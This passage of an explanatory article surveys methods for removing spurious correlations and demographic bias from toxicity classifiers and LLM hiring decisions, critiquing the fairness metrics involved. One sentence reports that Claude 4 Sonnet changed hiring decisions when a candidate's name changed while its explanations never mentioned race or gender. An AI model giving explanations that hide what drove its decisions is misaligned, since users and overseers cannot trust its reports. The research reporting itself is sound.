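But the standard replacement sets do not include swapping "boy" for "girl", so the training did not require the models to ignore gender. When Pruksachatkun and colleagues added pairs such as "he" and "she", which should have helped, the score got worse in both models. They suggest that the pairs helped only with comments about men and women, not those about other genders or sexual orientation. That could explain a small improvement, but it doesn't readily explain a decline.

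Results on Bias in Bios fit the original idea better. The fairness measure there was only the difference in true positive rates between men and women. In the small network, interval bounds without gender swaps reduced this difference only from 0.131 to 0.127, and accuracy fell from 78.7% to 74.3%. Adding the swaps reduced the difference to 0.104, with 74.9% accuracy. In BERT, SAFER reduced it from 0.148 to 0.134, or to 0.097 with swaps. In the small network, though, an older method that removes gender from word representations did almost as well as interval bounds with swaps (0.106) and was more accurate (76.7%).

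### A low score from a classifier that rarely flags anything

The Jigsaw results are harder to interpret because the equalized odds score measures the differences between rates but not how large the rates are. Suppose a classifier flags 20% of harmless comments about gay people and 5% of harmless comments overall. The difference is 0.15. If the developer raises the threshold until the rates are 0.4% and 0.1%, the difference falls to 0.003, yet a harmless comment about gay people is still four times as likely to be flagged. The difference between true positive rates can shrink in the same way when a classifier stops catching abuse of any kind. A classifier that never predicts "toxic" has a score of zero.

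The small network with interval bounds may be close to this. Its false positive part of 0.005 means every group's false positive rate was within half a percentage point of the overall rate. Harmless comments about some groups are more heated than those about others, so such similar rates are more plausible if all were near zero.

The robustness results suggest the same thing. The network was right on 93.4% of comments under every allowed replacement. About 8% of Civil Comments are toxic, so if the test comments were similar, a classifier that flagged nothing would have been right on about 92% under every replacement. When most comments are harmless, a classifier can easily be robust by labeling almost all of them harmless. The network did catch some toxic comments, since its true positive rates differed between groups. But without those rates, the fall from 0.508 to 0.184 is weak evidence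 of fairness.

A classifier that had started to flag more comments could also explain why gender swaps seemed to do harm. In the small network, the swaps raised the AUC from 0.913 to 0.947 and left the true positive part almost unchanged, but increased the false positive part from 0.005 to 0.062.

Pruksachatkun and colleagues offer some evidence that the models relied less on gender. They took 488 harmless comments that the ordinary small network had flagged and the robust one had not, and used an explanation method to find the five most influential words in each comment for each network. Gender words made up 37 of the roughly 2,440 words for the ordinary network and 23 for the robust one. The number fell, as expected, but gender words were too rare even in the ordinary network to account for most of the corrected errors. Words for sexual orientation might account for more, but the count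 did not include them.

### Invariant risk minimization

Substitution methods need someone to decide which words are interchangeable. Invariant risk minimization, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, needs data from several environments instead. It looks for a summary of the input, Φ, for which one and the same final classifier is the best possible in every environment. Solving this exactly is very hard, because each candidate summary requires finding the best classifier for every environment separately. The practical version multiplies the model's raw scores by a number w, fixed at 1, and minimises

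Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (slope of Rᵉ(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. The slope shows whether making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would reduce that loss. If it would, the scores are not the best ones for that environment, and the penalty grows.

Suppose that 80% of comments about Black people and 20% of other comments are toxic in one environment, and that the figures are 90% and 10% in another. Each environment has equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments. After ordinary training on both, a classifier that uses only the subject would give comments about Black people the average probability of 85%, or a raw score of about 1.73, and all others a score of −1.73. These scores are too extreme for the first environment and not extreme enough for the second, so the slope of the loss with respect to a multiplier on the scores is about 0.087 in the first and −0.087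 in the second. Squaring the slopes and multiplying by λ = 100 gives penalties that total about 1.5. Using the subject lowers the ordinary loss, summed over both environments, by only 0.54 compared with guessing, so the total loss is lower if the classifier ignores the subject almost entirely.

Arjovsky and colleagues show that minimising the loss in the worst environment amounts to minimising a weighted average of the environments' losses. Any weighted average of 80% and 90% lies between them, so the subject of a comment remains a strong sign of toxicity.

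### Reversing the correlation in Civil Comments

Adragna and colleagues compared invariant risk minimization (IRM) with ordinary training on toxicity classification, using environments like those in the example. They selected comments from Civil Comments so that half were toxic and half were about a chosen group. In the two training environments, 20% and 10% of comments went against the correlation between being about the group and being toxic. In the test environment, 90% did, so 10% of the comments about the group were toxic, compared with 90% of the rest. They repeated the experiment for four groups. They measured the equalized odds gap as the average of the differences in false positive and false negative rates, in percentage points.

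| Comments about | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, IRM | Equalized odds gap, ordinary | Equalized odds gap, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 48.2% | 58.1% | 49.6 | 29.8 |
| Muslims | 48.6% | 57.0% | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| LGBTQ people | 55.7% | 60.5% | 38.2 | 23.6 |
| People with mental illness or learning disabilities | 63.0% | 62.5% | 26.9 | 25.0 |

For three of the four groups, the more robust classifier was also clearly fairer, as the argument predicts. It was less accurate on data like the training data, where IRM got 79% to 81% right and ordinary training got 83% to 85%.

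To check whether IRM worked for the expected reason, Adragna and colleagues gave both classifiers an extra input indicating whether the comment was about the group. For comments about Black people, accuracy in the test environment fell by 9.4 points with ordinary training but by only 2.1 with IRM. The classifier trained with IRM had therefore learned to rely less on the comment's subject, though it still relied on it somewhat.

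The improvement is modest. Guessing would get 50% right in the test environment, and Adragna and colleagues estimate that a classifier whose predictions didn't depend on a comment's subject could reach about 80%. IRM covered less than a third of the distance from 48.2% to 80%, and it left an equalized odds gap of almost 30 points. It had done far better on images of handwritten digits whose colour was a misleading clue, raising accuracy from 17% to 66.9%. One likely reason is that a model can detect a digit's colour directly but has to infer a comment's subject from many words.

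The reversal is also artificial, since no real forum is likely to have toxicity in 10% of comments about Black people and 90% of everything else. The unrealistic mix greatly affects accuracy, but it matters less for the equalized odds gap, which only compares comments with the same label. If the researchers chose comments at random within each combination of subject and label, the gap should be about the same whatever the mix. The training data are a bigger problem because 80% to 90% of their comments about Black people were toxic, compared with about 28% in the full dataset. Ordinary training on the full dataset would probably produce a much smaller gap, leaving less for IRM to remove. Adragna and colleagues suggest using sections of a site like Reddit as natural environments, but they did not test this.

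They also used the test environment to choose the settings. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations, discarded those that overfitted, and kept the one with the highest combined accuracy on the training and test environments. Earlier work on IRM had done the same, and both methods benefited. But IRM has more settings to adjust, including λ, which ranged from 100 to 1,000,000. A developer would not normally have data in which the correlation is reversed, and a developer who did could add it to the training set.

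### Comment length as a stable feature

If IRM relied less on the subject of a comment, it had to rely on something else. Adragna and colleagues tried to find out what by representing each comment more simply, as either the sum or the average of its word vectors. The sum and the average point in the same direction and so carry the same meaning, but the sum tends to be larger for longer comments. Both versions also included the input indicating whether the comment is about the group.

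| Representation | Ordinary, training environments | Ordinary, test environment | IRM, training environments | IRM, test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 84.5% | 56.5% | 80.0% | 62.3% |
| Average | 85.1% | 12.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

With averages, IRM did no better than chance in any environment, as though it had found no stable feature. Adragna and colleagues conclude that the feature it had used before was probably the length of the comment. The evidence is indirect, and averaging also makes the word features much smaller relative to the input for the group, which could make them harder for a linear model to use. A classifier trained the ordinary way got 12.0% right in the test environment, close to the 10% it would get from the subject alone, so it also seems to have made almost no use of the words.

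If the conclusion is right, the classifier was fairer because it had replaced one shortcut with another, comment length. Length predicts toxicity about equally well in both training environments, so IRM's criterion does not rule it out. Yet length does not make a comment toxic, and the pattern may disappear on a platform such as Twitter, which limits post length. Adding environments with different typical lengths could expose this shortcut, but researchers would have to think of including them.

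### Giving groups equal weight

When the training data include group labels, a developer can remove a correlation by weighting. The groups are combinations of a label and a feature, such as harmless comments about gay people. Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, write the weighted loss as

L = (1/n) Σⱼ (nⱼ/K) Σₖ (average loss in the group with label j and feature value k)

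where n is the number of examples, nⱼ the number with label j, and K the number of values the feature can take. Suppose that a forum has 1,000 comments, of which 100 are about gay people.

| Comments | Number | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, about gay people | 60 | 1.25 | 75 |
| Toxic, on other subjects | 90 | 0.83 | 75 |
| Harmless, about gay people | 40 | 10.63 | 425 |
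| Harmless, on other subjects | 810 | 0.52 | 425 |

Before weighting, 60% of the comments about gay people are toxic, compared with 10% of the others. After weighting, the toxic share is 15% in both groups, so a comment's subject no longer predicts its label. Swapping identity terms alone would not achieve this. But 40 comments now carry almost half the total weight, and a large network can memorise them.

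Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) sets the weights during training. It minimises the average loss of the group where that loss is highest, so it keeps giving more weight to the group the model currently handles worst. Arjovsky and colleagues' objection to minimising the loss in the worst environment does not apply here, because the correlation had the same direction in all their environments, whereas group DRO can give more weight to the examples that go against it.

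Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group DRO fails when applied naively to large networks. These networks can fit every training example, so the training loss is close to zero in every group and the method has no large differences between groups to correct. The errors appear only on new data. With a stronger penalty on the weights, or with training stopped early, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one sentence-comparison task.

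Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer of a network. The developer trains the network in the usual way, freezes all the other layers, and retrains the last one on a sample with equal numbers from each group. They found that ordinary training already teaches a network to represent the useful features well, along with the spurious ones, and that the problem is mainly how the last layer combines them.

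These methods all require group labels, which are expensive. Zhou and Zhu estimate them from a first model's mistakes, treating the examples it classifies correctly as the majority group for their label and the ones it misclassifies as the minority. This avoids the expense, but a model can also misclassify a comment because of sarcasm or an annotator's error, and those comments get extra weight too.

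### Groups that a language model proposes

In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava reported a way to form groups without human labels. Their system, UNMASK, gives GPT-4o training texts without their labels and has it propose surface patterns, each written as a line of code that is true or false for any text. GPT-4o proposed 1,695 patterns for Civil Comments. The system removed duplicates and faulty code, tested which patterns predicted a label, and kept ten. It then edited the patterns out of comments to check that the classifier relied on them. Finally, it grouped comments by their label and by whether each pattern was present, and used these groups for deep feature reweighting.

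Their test measures accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight groups, and reports the lowest of the 16 figures.

| Training | BERT, worst-group accuracy | RoBERTa, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting with UNMASK's groups | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Deep feature reweighting with human labels (Kirichenko and colleagues) | 70.1% | Not reported |

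UNMASK matched the result for human labels, though the two results come from different papers. The method does not work on every task. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only BERT's last layer on a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, worst-group accuracy fell from 62.1% to 37.9%.

Six of the ten patterns contain words for religious, racial or sexual groups, and a seventh concerns racism and sexism. The other three are interjections, frequent use of "you", and derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". None of the ten picks out comments about men or women, so a bias between the two could go unnoticed.

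"Idiot" is an odd word to count as spurious in a toxicity classifier, because calling someone an idiot is a large part of what makes a comment toxic. UNMASK starts from a statistical definition close to that of Gardner and colleagues, under which any feature that predicts the label may be spurious. Ravuru and Srivastava say that words like "excellent" correlate with the label in film reviews because they are what the task measures. Insults correlate with toxicity for the same reason. The edits did not distinguish these relevant features from spurious ones. Removing derogatory words lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 66.8 percentage points, more than any other pattern, but a good classifier should respond strongly to their removal.

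### What worst-group accuracy leaves out

Worst-group accuracy is harder to game than a score based only on differences. A classifier that never flags anything gets 0%, because it misses every toxic comment. A result of 72% means that the classifier is right at least 72% of the time in each of the 16 combinations of group and label, but it doesn't show how far the other 15 figures are above that minimum. The measure also excludes comments that mention none of the groups, so it cannot show whether a harmless comment about gay people is more likely to be flagged than one about cooking.

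Worst-group accuracy, the minimum across groups, can rise while false positives increase. Suppose a classifier catches 59% of toxic comments about Christians and passes 85% of harmless comments about gay people. After retraining, it catches 72% and passes 75%. Worst-group accuracy has risen by 13 points, but the false positive rate for comments about gay people has gone from 15% to 25%.

UNMASK may have improved worst-group accuracy partly by making BERT more likely to flag comments. Ordinary BERT was least accurate on toxic comments about Christians, so its main fault, judged by worst-group accuracy, was missing abuse. Most training comments are harmless, and retraining on equal numbers of toxic and harmless ones makes any classifier more likely to flag comments. Average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%, which is consistent with more false alarms. Ravuru and Srivastava also tried groups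 based on the ten words most strongly associated with toxicity, all insults. Using these groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy to 64.8% on average, with large differences between runs, so almost half of UNMASK's improvement was possible without any information about identity.

Another of their comparisons gives accuracy for all 16 combinations of group and toxicity. It used a method called product of experts, which trains the main model alongside a small one that is given only the spurious patterns, so that the main model learns what those patterns cannot explain. Worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with UNMASK's patterns and 69.3% with the ten insults. Compared with the average of three simpler approaches, UNMASK's model was more accurate on harmless comments about all eight groups, by up to 6.1 points, with the largest gains for comments about Black and LGBTQ people. It was less accurate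 on toxic comments about every group, by up to 5.9 points. A website that mainly wanted to stop removing harmless comments about minorities would have reason to choose UNMASK's model, despite its lower worst-group accuracy.

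## What remains after removal, and what removal costs

A model can keep a bias even after developers remove most of the matching correlation from its training data. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tested this in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, using three tasks where no single word should indicate the answer. In QNLI, a model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and in QQP, it judges whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. The third task used SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs. In its training set, the word "nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 examples with other labels.

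### Word biases that survive reweighting

Weighting by group, as in the previous section, balances one feature or a few. Serrano and colleagues balanced thousands of words at once. They looked for a weight qᵢ for each training example i such that

Σ qᵢ (examples with word j and label y) / Σ qᵢ (examples with word j) = 1 / (number of labels)

for every label y and nearly every word j that occurs at least 100 times. No set of weights satisfies all of these equations exactly, so a program searched for the closest fit. The table gives the average deviation in percentage points. For single words it is the deviation from equal label shares, and for pairs of adjacent words the deviation from the dataset's overall shares.

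| Dataset | Words balanced | Single words, before | After | Word pairs, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 3,866 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| QNLI | 3,770 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
| QQP | 4,386 | 15.4 | 4.7 | 21.5 | 22.4 |

On a fourth dataset, MNLI, the deviation for single words started small and rose from 2.2 to 8.4 points, so the researchers did not train models on it.

The test used the 50 words most strongly linked to each label. It compared accuracy on examples that had the usual label for such a word with accuracy on those that had an unusual one. A model that doesn't rely on the words should do equally well on both. For RoBERTa models trained on the original SNLI and QQP data, if errors fell at random, the probability of such a large advantage on the usual labels was at most 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷. After reweighting, it was still at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The evidence of bias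 disappeared only on QNLI, where it had been weak from the start.

RoBERTa could have learned such biases from its pretraining text. But small networks with no other training data were also biased after reweighting on all three datasets. On QQP, the evidence of bias was even stronger than before.

Serrano and colleagues suggest two explanations. First, reweighting gives the 13 unusual examples of "nobody" more influence but doesn't make them more varied, so a model still learns little about what such examples have in common. Second, the word pairs became more informative, so a model could learn the old associations through them. Schwartz and Stanovsky predicted this second problem for balanced data, although the table shows it only in the data, not in the models' predictions.

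The test's probabilities measure how certain it is that a bias exists, not how large it is, so they can't show how much reweighting helped. A model could also do worse on examples with unusual labels without using the word, because those examples may be harder or wrongly labelled.

### Removing a concept from a model's representation

Developers can also try to remove a concept from inside the model. A network turns each text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and bases its prediction on those numbers. If the numbers contained no information about gender, the prediction could not depend on gender. This approach is appealing for concepts that a list of words can't capture.

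Two common methods use a probe, a second classifier that tries to predict the concept from the representation. In null-space projection, the probe's weights define a direction u of length 1, and the method removes whatever lies along it:

z′ = z − (z · u)u

It then trains a new probe on what is left and repeats the step until the probes fail. In adversarial training, the network learns its main task while also learning to make the probe fail.

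*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that both methods can go wrong even in very favourable conditions. The proof assumes that separate numbers represent the concept and the main task, and that the concept's numbers are enough to identify it perfectly. The probe may still use the main task's numbers as well, because training favours a wide margin between the two classes. For example, if most of the men near the boundary are surgeons, using profession as well as gender widens the margin.

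Suppose one number represents profession (1 for surgeons, −1 for nurses) and another represents gender (1 for men, −1 for women). A probe for gender has learned the direction (0.6, 0.8), so it relies partly on profession. The projection changes the profession number as follows.

| Person | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | 1 | 0.16 |
| Female surgeon | 1 | 1.12 |
| Male nurse | −1 | −1.12 |
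| Female nurse | −1 | −0.16 |

A classifier that used only the profession number was fair before the projection. Now it is much less confident about male surgeons than about female ones, and it would score a male surgeon with a gender number of 1.5 at −0.08 and label him a nurse. A second projection would remove everything, because the representation had only two dimensions.

Kumar and colleagues found both problems in practice. They started with classifiers that did not use the concept, so a sound method should have left them unchanged. In one test, the classifier had to detect contradictions, and the concept was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". Null-space projection eventually reduced the classifier to guessing whenever the concept and the label were correlated. On two sets of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

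Stopping removal early, the usual precaution, can leave a classifier more sensitive to the concept than it was at the start. In a test on artificial sentences, the concept matched the label 80% of the time. At the point in the removal where accuracy first dropped, changing the concept moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before removal began.

Adversarial training reduced the contradiction classifier's dependence on negation but did not eliminate it, and it made no significant difference on the tweets. Removal is difficult partly because the probe's accuracy is a poor measure of what remains. If 80% of surgeons are men and 80% of nurses are women, a probe can guess gender correctly 80% of the time from a representation of profession alone. It can have the same accuracy on a representation that also contains traces of gender.

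The proofs cover linear classifiers on a fixed representation, and some newer methods do not depend on repeated probing. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) tested one such method on posts from four question-and-answer sites. With a Llama model, the method reduced a gap in true positive rates linked to users' display names from 4.5 points to 1.5 on Stack Overflow, but only from 6.0 to 5.4 on Super User. Performance on the main task fell by one or two points on each site.

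### Proxies in anonymised résumés

Removing names and pronouns leaves many proxies, which are other details that are correlated with a protected attribute and can stand in for it. Several weak proxies can together be strong evidence of a person's group. Suppose that five hobbies are each twice as common among men as among women, and independent of one another within each group. A man is then 2⁵ = 32 times as likely as a woman to list all five on a résumé. If there are equal numbers of men and women, the probability that a résumé listing all five came from a man is 97%.

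Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, measured this with 18 language models and invented résumés for jobs in Singapore. They wrote 100 résumés without personal details, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. The qualifications stayed the same. They scored the models' guesses by F1, where 1 is perfect. Gemini 3 Flash identified ethnicity with a score of 0.97 when it saw all the details and 0.13 when it saw none, and languages alone were enough. For gender, the clues accumulated:

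| Details on the résumé | F1 for gender |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.98 |

The details also affected the models' choices. When a model compared each version with the plain résumé, the gap in win rates between the most and least successful groups averaged 6.5 percentage points. Chinese men did best and Indian candidates worst. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably help.

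Some of these details might matter to an employer, since a robotics club suggests technical interest and a second language is useful in many jobs. Tan and colleagues therefore tested versions that differed only in the stated language, for jobs that did not require a second language. The version associated with Chinese candidates still won most often in all four models. They deliberately chose stereotyped details, so the gaps show what models can respond to but do not measure how much discrimination occurs in real hiring.

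A developer could delete these sections too, but then an applicant would lose credit for speaking Tamil when the job involves Tamil-speaking customers. Deleting proxies also has no clear stopping point, since writing style can reveal an author's group.

### Losing accuracy when the remaining features are sufficient

A model presumably loses accuracy if the deleted feature contained information that the others lack. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that it can lose accuracy even when the remaining features completely determine the label. This happens when a model has more features than training examples, so that many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly. Training then tends to find the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

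Their example has three genuine features and one spurious one, which can be described in terms of toxicity. Suppose a comment's true severity is

y = 2 × insults + 2 × threats + 2 × obscenities

and that a number s for the comment's subject happens to equal

s = insults + 2 × threats − 2 × obscenities

The only training example contains one insult and nothing else, so y = 2 and s = 1. A model without s fits it by giving insults a weight of 2, so its squared weights sum to 4. A model with s can fit it by giving insults and s a weight of 1 each, for a sum of 2. The example gives neither model direct information about threats or obscenities, but the second model's weight on s implies a guess about both.

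| Comment | True severity | Model with s | Model without s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One insult | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One insult, one threat | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| One insult, one obscenity | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The guess is right for threats and wrong for obscenities, so removing s harms the group with more threatening comments and helps the group with more obscene ones. (One sentence in the paper reverses this, but its numbers are clear.) If nine in ten comments were threatening and the rest obscene, removing s would raise the average squared error from 1.6 to 4.

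In general, the weight on s is

w = θᵀΠβ / (1 + βᵀΠβ)

where θ contains the true weights for the label, β the weights that produce s, and Π keeps only the directions that the training examples cover. In the example this is 2 / (1 + 1) = 1. The weight depends entirely on what the training data cover, whereas its effect on errors depends on what they leave out. For this reason, Khani and Liang prove that balancing the data is no guarantee either. Even if s and the label are independent in both the training and test data, removing s can raise or lower the error. Removing one spurious feature can also increase the model's reliance on another.

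They found similar effects with real comments. They trained one toxicity classifier on 500 comments that contained identity terms, and another with the terms masked. Overall accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 89.0%, but accuracy on harmless comments containing "gay" rose by 19 percentage points, while accuracy on toxic ones fell by 40.

Differences between the 17 identity terms also shrank. The largest gap in true positive rates fell from 70.1 points to 28.4, and the largest gap in true negative rates fell from 20.5 to 1.8. So masking made the classifier's error rates more equal across terms, partly by making it miss far more abuse of gay people. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a website weighs wrongly removed comments against abuse that stays up.

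With so few training comments, these figures probably exaggerate the problem for large systems. In an experiment with images of digits, the accuracy gap narrowed as the training set grew. Khani and Liang also propose a remedy that needs only unlabelled data. They use the model that sees the spurious feature to label extra examples, then train a second model on those labels without the feature. On photographs of celebrities, this recovered most of the lost accuracy. It helped less with toxicity detection, where some of the loss was unavoidable because the correct label can depend on the identity term. Annotators had also marked some harmless comments as toxic, such as "username is gay".

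A summary by the Stanford AI Lab distinguishes this mechanism from two others. The remaining features may be too vague, as in the biographies that could describe a nurse or a surgeon, or the removal may damage the remaining features, as null-space projection does. Vague features need to be replaced with better ones, damage from removal needs a better removal method, and the mechanism described above needs more varied data.

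### Removing race and gender directions from language models

The best evidence that removal can work comes from hiring tests with large language models. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real IT résumés, changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included a warning against bias.

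In a simple version of the test, the warnings seemed to work, and the gaps in interview rates were below 2 percentage points. The gaps returned when the prompt included realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11, and three commercial models had gaps of 6 to 9 points. The racial gaps all favoured Black candidates over white ones, and the smaller gender gaps favoured women. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

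The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and none of its explanations mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the internal representations of four models with public parameters. They ran each model on a separate set of artificial scenarios and averaged its representations for each group. The difference between the averages gave a direction u for race, and another for gender. At every layer and every word, they moved the representation v to the midpoint b between the two groups:

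v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

For example, if white candidates averaged 3 along the race direction and Black candidates averaged 1, the edit would set every candidate's value to 2. The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most tests and under 2.5 points in all of them.

The method probably avoids the problem that Kumar and colleagues found because it learns from scenarios built from templates that change only the person described. Race and gender are therefore not correlated with qualifications, so the direction is less likely to include anything relevant to the job. The method also moves each representation once, to a typical value, instead of deleting one direction after another. In early trials, setting the value to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

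When the résumés had no names but mentioned an alumni group, a proxy for race, the models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges, such as Morehouse, over those from mostly white universities, such as Emory. An edit based on names substantially reduced that gap too, which anonymising a résumé would not do.

The drawbacks of removal varied between models. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the share of candidates accepted in a realistic test.

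| Model | MMLU, before | After | Accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting bias, but this cannot fully explain the last row. Raising the less favoured group's acceptance rate to match the other's increases the average by half the gap, which is 6 points for a gap of 12. Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose by 13.5 points, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient in general.

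An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025), *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, was less successful. They had a much smaller model, Gemma 2B, decide on invented university and job applicants. They searched for the part of its representation that encoded race and replaced it with an average over all races. This reduced a score for racial differences in decisions by 58% for university admissions and 38% for hiring. But when they presented the same admissions data as a bulleted list instead of a sentence, the edit reduced the acceptance rate from 41% to about 4%. The bias score still fell by two thirds, because decisions can't differ much by race when the model rejects nearly everyone.

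### Hiring bias in newer models

Studies from 2026 have mostly followed up the bias rather than the edit. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used an automated search on the same résumés and again found biases in favour of women in five of seven models, and biases linked to Black-sounding names in five. It also found that a model responded to an applicant's knowledge of Spanish, a bias Karvonen and Marks had not looked for.

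*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), a larger audit, found smaller gaps. It tested 14 models on over 24,000 pairs of applications each. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.1 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later either had no significant gap or favoured Black candidates, by at most 3 points. But a model with small gaps in its decisions may still distinguish race and gender internally. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that tests of behaviour often understate the distinctions in a model's representations. It also found that shifting those representations along a direction linked to expertise changed how often models hired candidates.

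*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) compared 29 models and traced much of this bias to alignment, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Demographic effects were small before alignment and larger after it. The aligned models favoured women and Black candidates, which does not look like a correlation left over from human hiring, where experiments with invented résumés have usually found discrimination against Black applicants. The models also penalised disabled candidates, so an edit for race and gender would leave that bias in place.

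Some evidence also weighs against removing race from a model's representation at all. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that aligned models, unlike unaligned ones, often fail to represent race in their early layers when a text is ambiguous. The model might then not process a word such as "black" as racial, so its training against stereotypes would not take effect. The aligned models gave more stereotyped answers in word-association tests, and the researchers propose strengthening the representation of race instead of erasing it. Word association is a different task from choosing whom to interview, so the same edit could plausibly reduce bias in one and increase it in the other.

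## Which fairness measures an invariant model satisfies

If removal succeeds completely, a classifier's output never changes when only the unwanted feature of a text does. Whether this classifier is fair, as the last step of the argument concludes, depends on the fairness measure. Invariance compares each text with a counterfactual copy of itself, whereas demographic parity and equalized odds compare one group of texts with another.

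### Unequal toxicity rates

In Civil Comments, raters labelled about 28% of the comments that mention Black people toxic, compared with about 11% of all comments. Suppose the labels are correct and the rate for comments that don't mention Black people is also 11%. A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds, but here it would miss demographic parity by 17 percentage points.

An imperfect classifier with equal error rates has the same problem. If it flags a share t of toxic comments and a share f of harmless ones, then in a group where a share r of the comments is toxic it flags

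f + (t − f)r

The gap between the groups' flagging rates is therefore (t − f) times the gap in their toxicity rates. It disappears only if the toxicity rates are equal or if the classifier flags harmless comments as often as toxic ones, which would make the classifier useless.

Calibration, a third measure, requires a prediction to be equally reliable for both groups:

P(Y = 1 | A = 0, Ŷ = ŷ) = P(Y = 1 | A = 1, Ŷ = ŷ), for ŷ = 0 and ŷ = 1

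In each cell of the table, the first figure is for comments about Black people and the second is for other comments. The second classifier flags 5% of the harmless comments in each group. The third flags 11% of all comments in each group, and every comment it flags is toxic.

| Classifier | Toxic comments caught | All comments flagged | Flagged comments that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100%, 100% | 28%, 11% | 100%, 100% |
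| Equal error rates | 80%, 80% | 26%, 13% | 86%, 66% |
| Equal flagging | 39%, 100% | 11%, 11% | 100%, 100% |

The third classifier satisfies demographic parity by leaving up 61% of the toxic comments about Black people. It violates calibration because, of the comments it leaves up, 19% of those about Black people are toxic and none of the others are.

### Texts that cause labels and labels that cause texts

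Veitch and colleagues offer a way to predict which fairness measure an invariant classifier will satisfy. As before, Z is the thing that should not matter, and a classifier f is counterfactually invariant if its predictions do not change when Z does. Which measure such a classifier satisfies depends on the causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second.

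In some diagrams, the text causes the label. For example, shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it was helpful, so the votes Y depend on the text X. Z might be the review's sentiment, if the developer wants "Great shoes!" and "Bad shoes!" to count as equally helpful. In other diagrams, the label causes the text. For example, a film reviewer decides on a star rating and then writes a review to explain it. Z might be the film's genre.

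The two main datasets in this field seem to differ in causal direction. In Civil Comments, raters read a comment and then label it, so the text causes the label. In Bias in Bios, a person's occupation shapes the biography, so the label causes the text.

In either diagram, Z and Y can be associated although neither influences the other. One reason is a confounder, such as product type, which makes sentiment and votes associated if people review books more warmly than clothes and book buyers also click "helpful" more readily. The other reason is selection, as in the dataset that included only films with at least 100 reviews.

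Veitch and colleagues divide the text into the part that Z does not influence, here called X⊥, a part that Z influences but that has no causal link with Y, and a part connected with both. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, for example, and readers may find the detail helpful. The extra detail is then connected with both sentiment and votes. An invariant classifier can use only X⊥. They call the association between Y and Z purely spurious if

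Y ⟂ X | X⊥, Z

where ⟂ means "is independent of". In words, someone who knows X⊥ and Z learns nothing more about the label from the rest of the text. Their theorem covers three situations.

| Diagram | Reason for the association | What an invariant classifier satisfies | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | Confounding or selection | Equalized odds | f(X) ⟂ Z, given Y |
| Text causes label | Confounding only | Demographic parity | f(X) ⟂ Z |
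| Text causes label | Selection only, and the association is purely spurious | Equalized odds | f(X) ⟂ Z, given Y |

The biographies illustrate the first row. Words about operations are more common in men's biographies because more surgeons are men. The difference should disappear among surgeons alone, so a classifier that uses only these words has equal error rates for men and women but predicts "surgeon" more often for men.

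The second row fits a forum where stricter moderators happen to handle the sections in which people discuss gay rights, so identical comments are labeled toxic more often there. An invariant classifier flags comments there and elsewhere equally often, which seems right because the comments in those sections are no more toxic.

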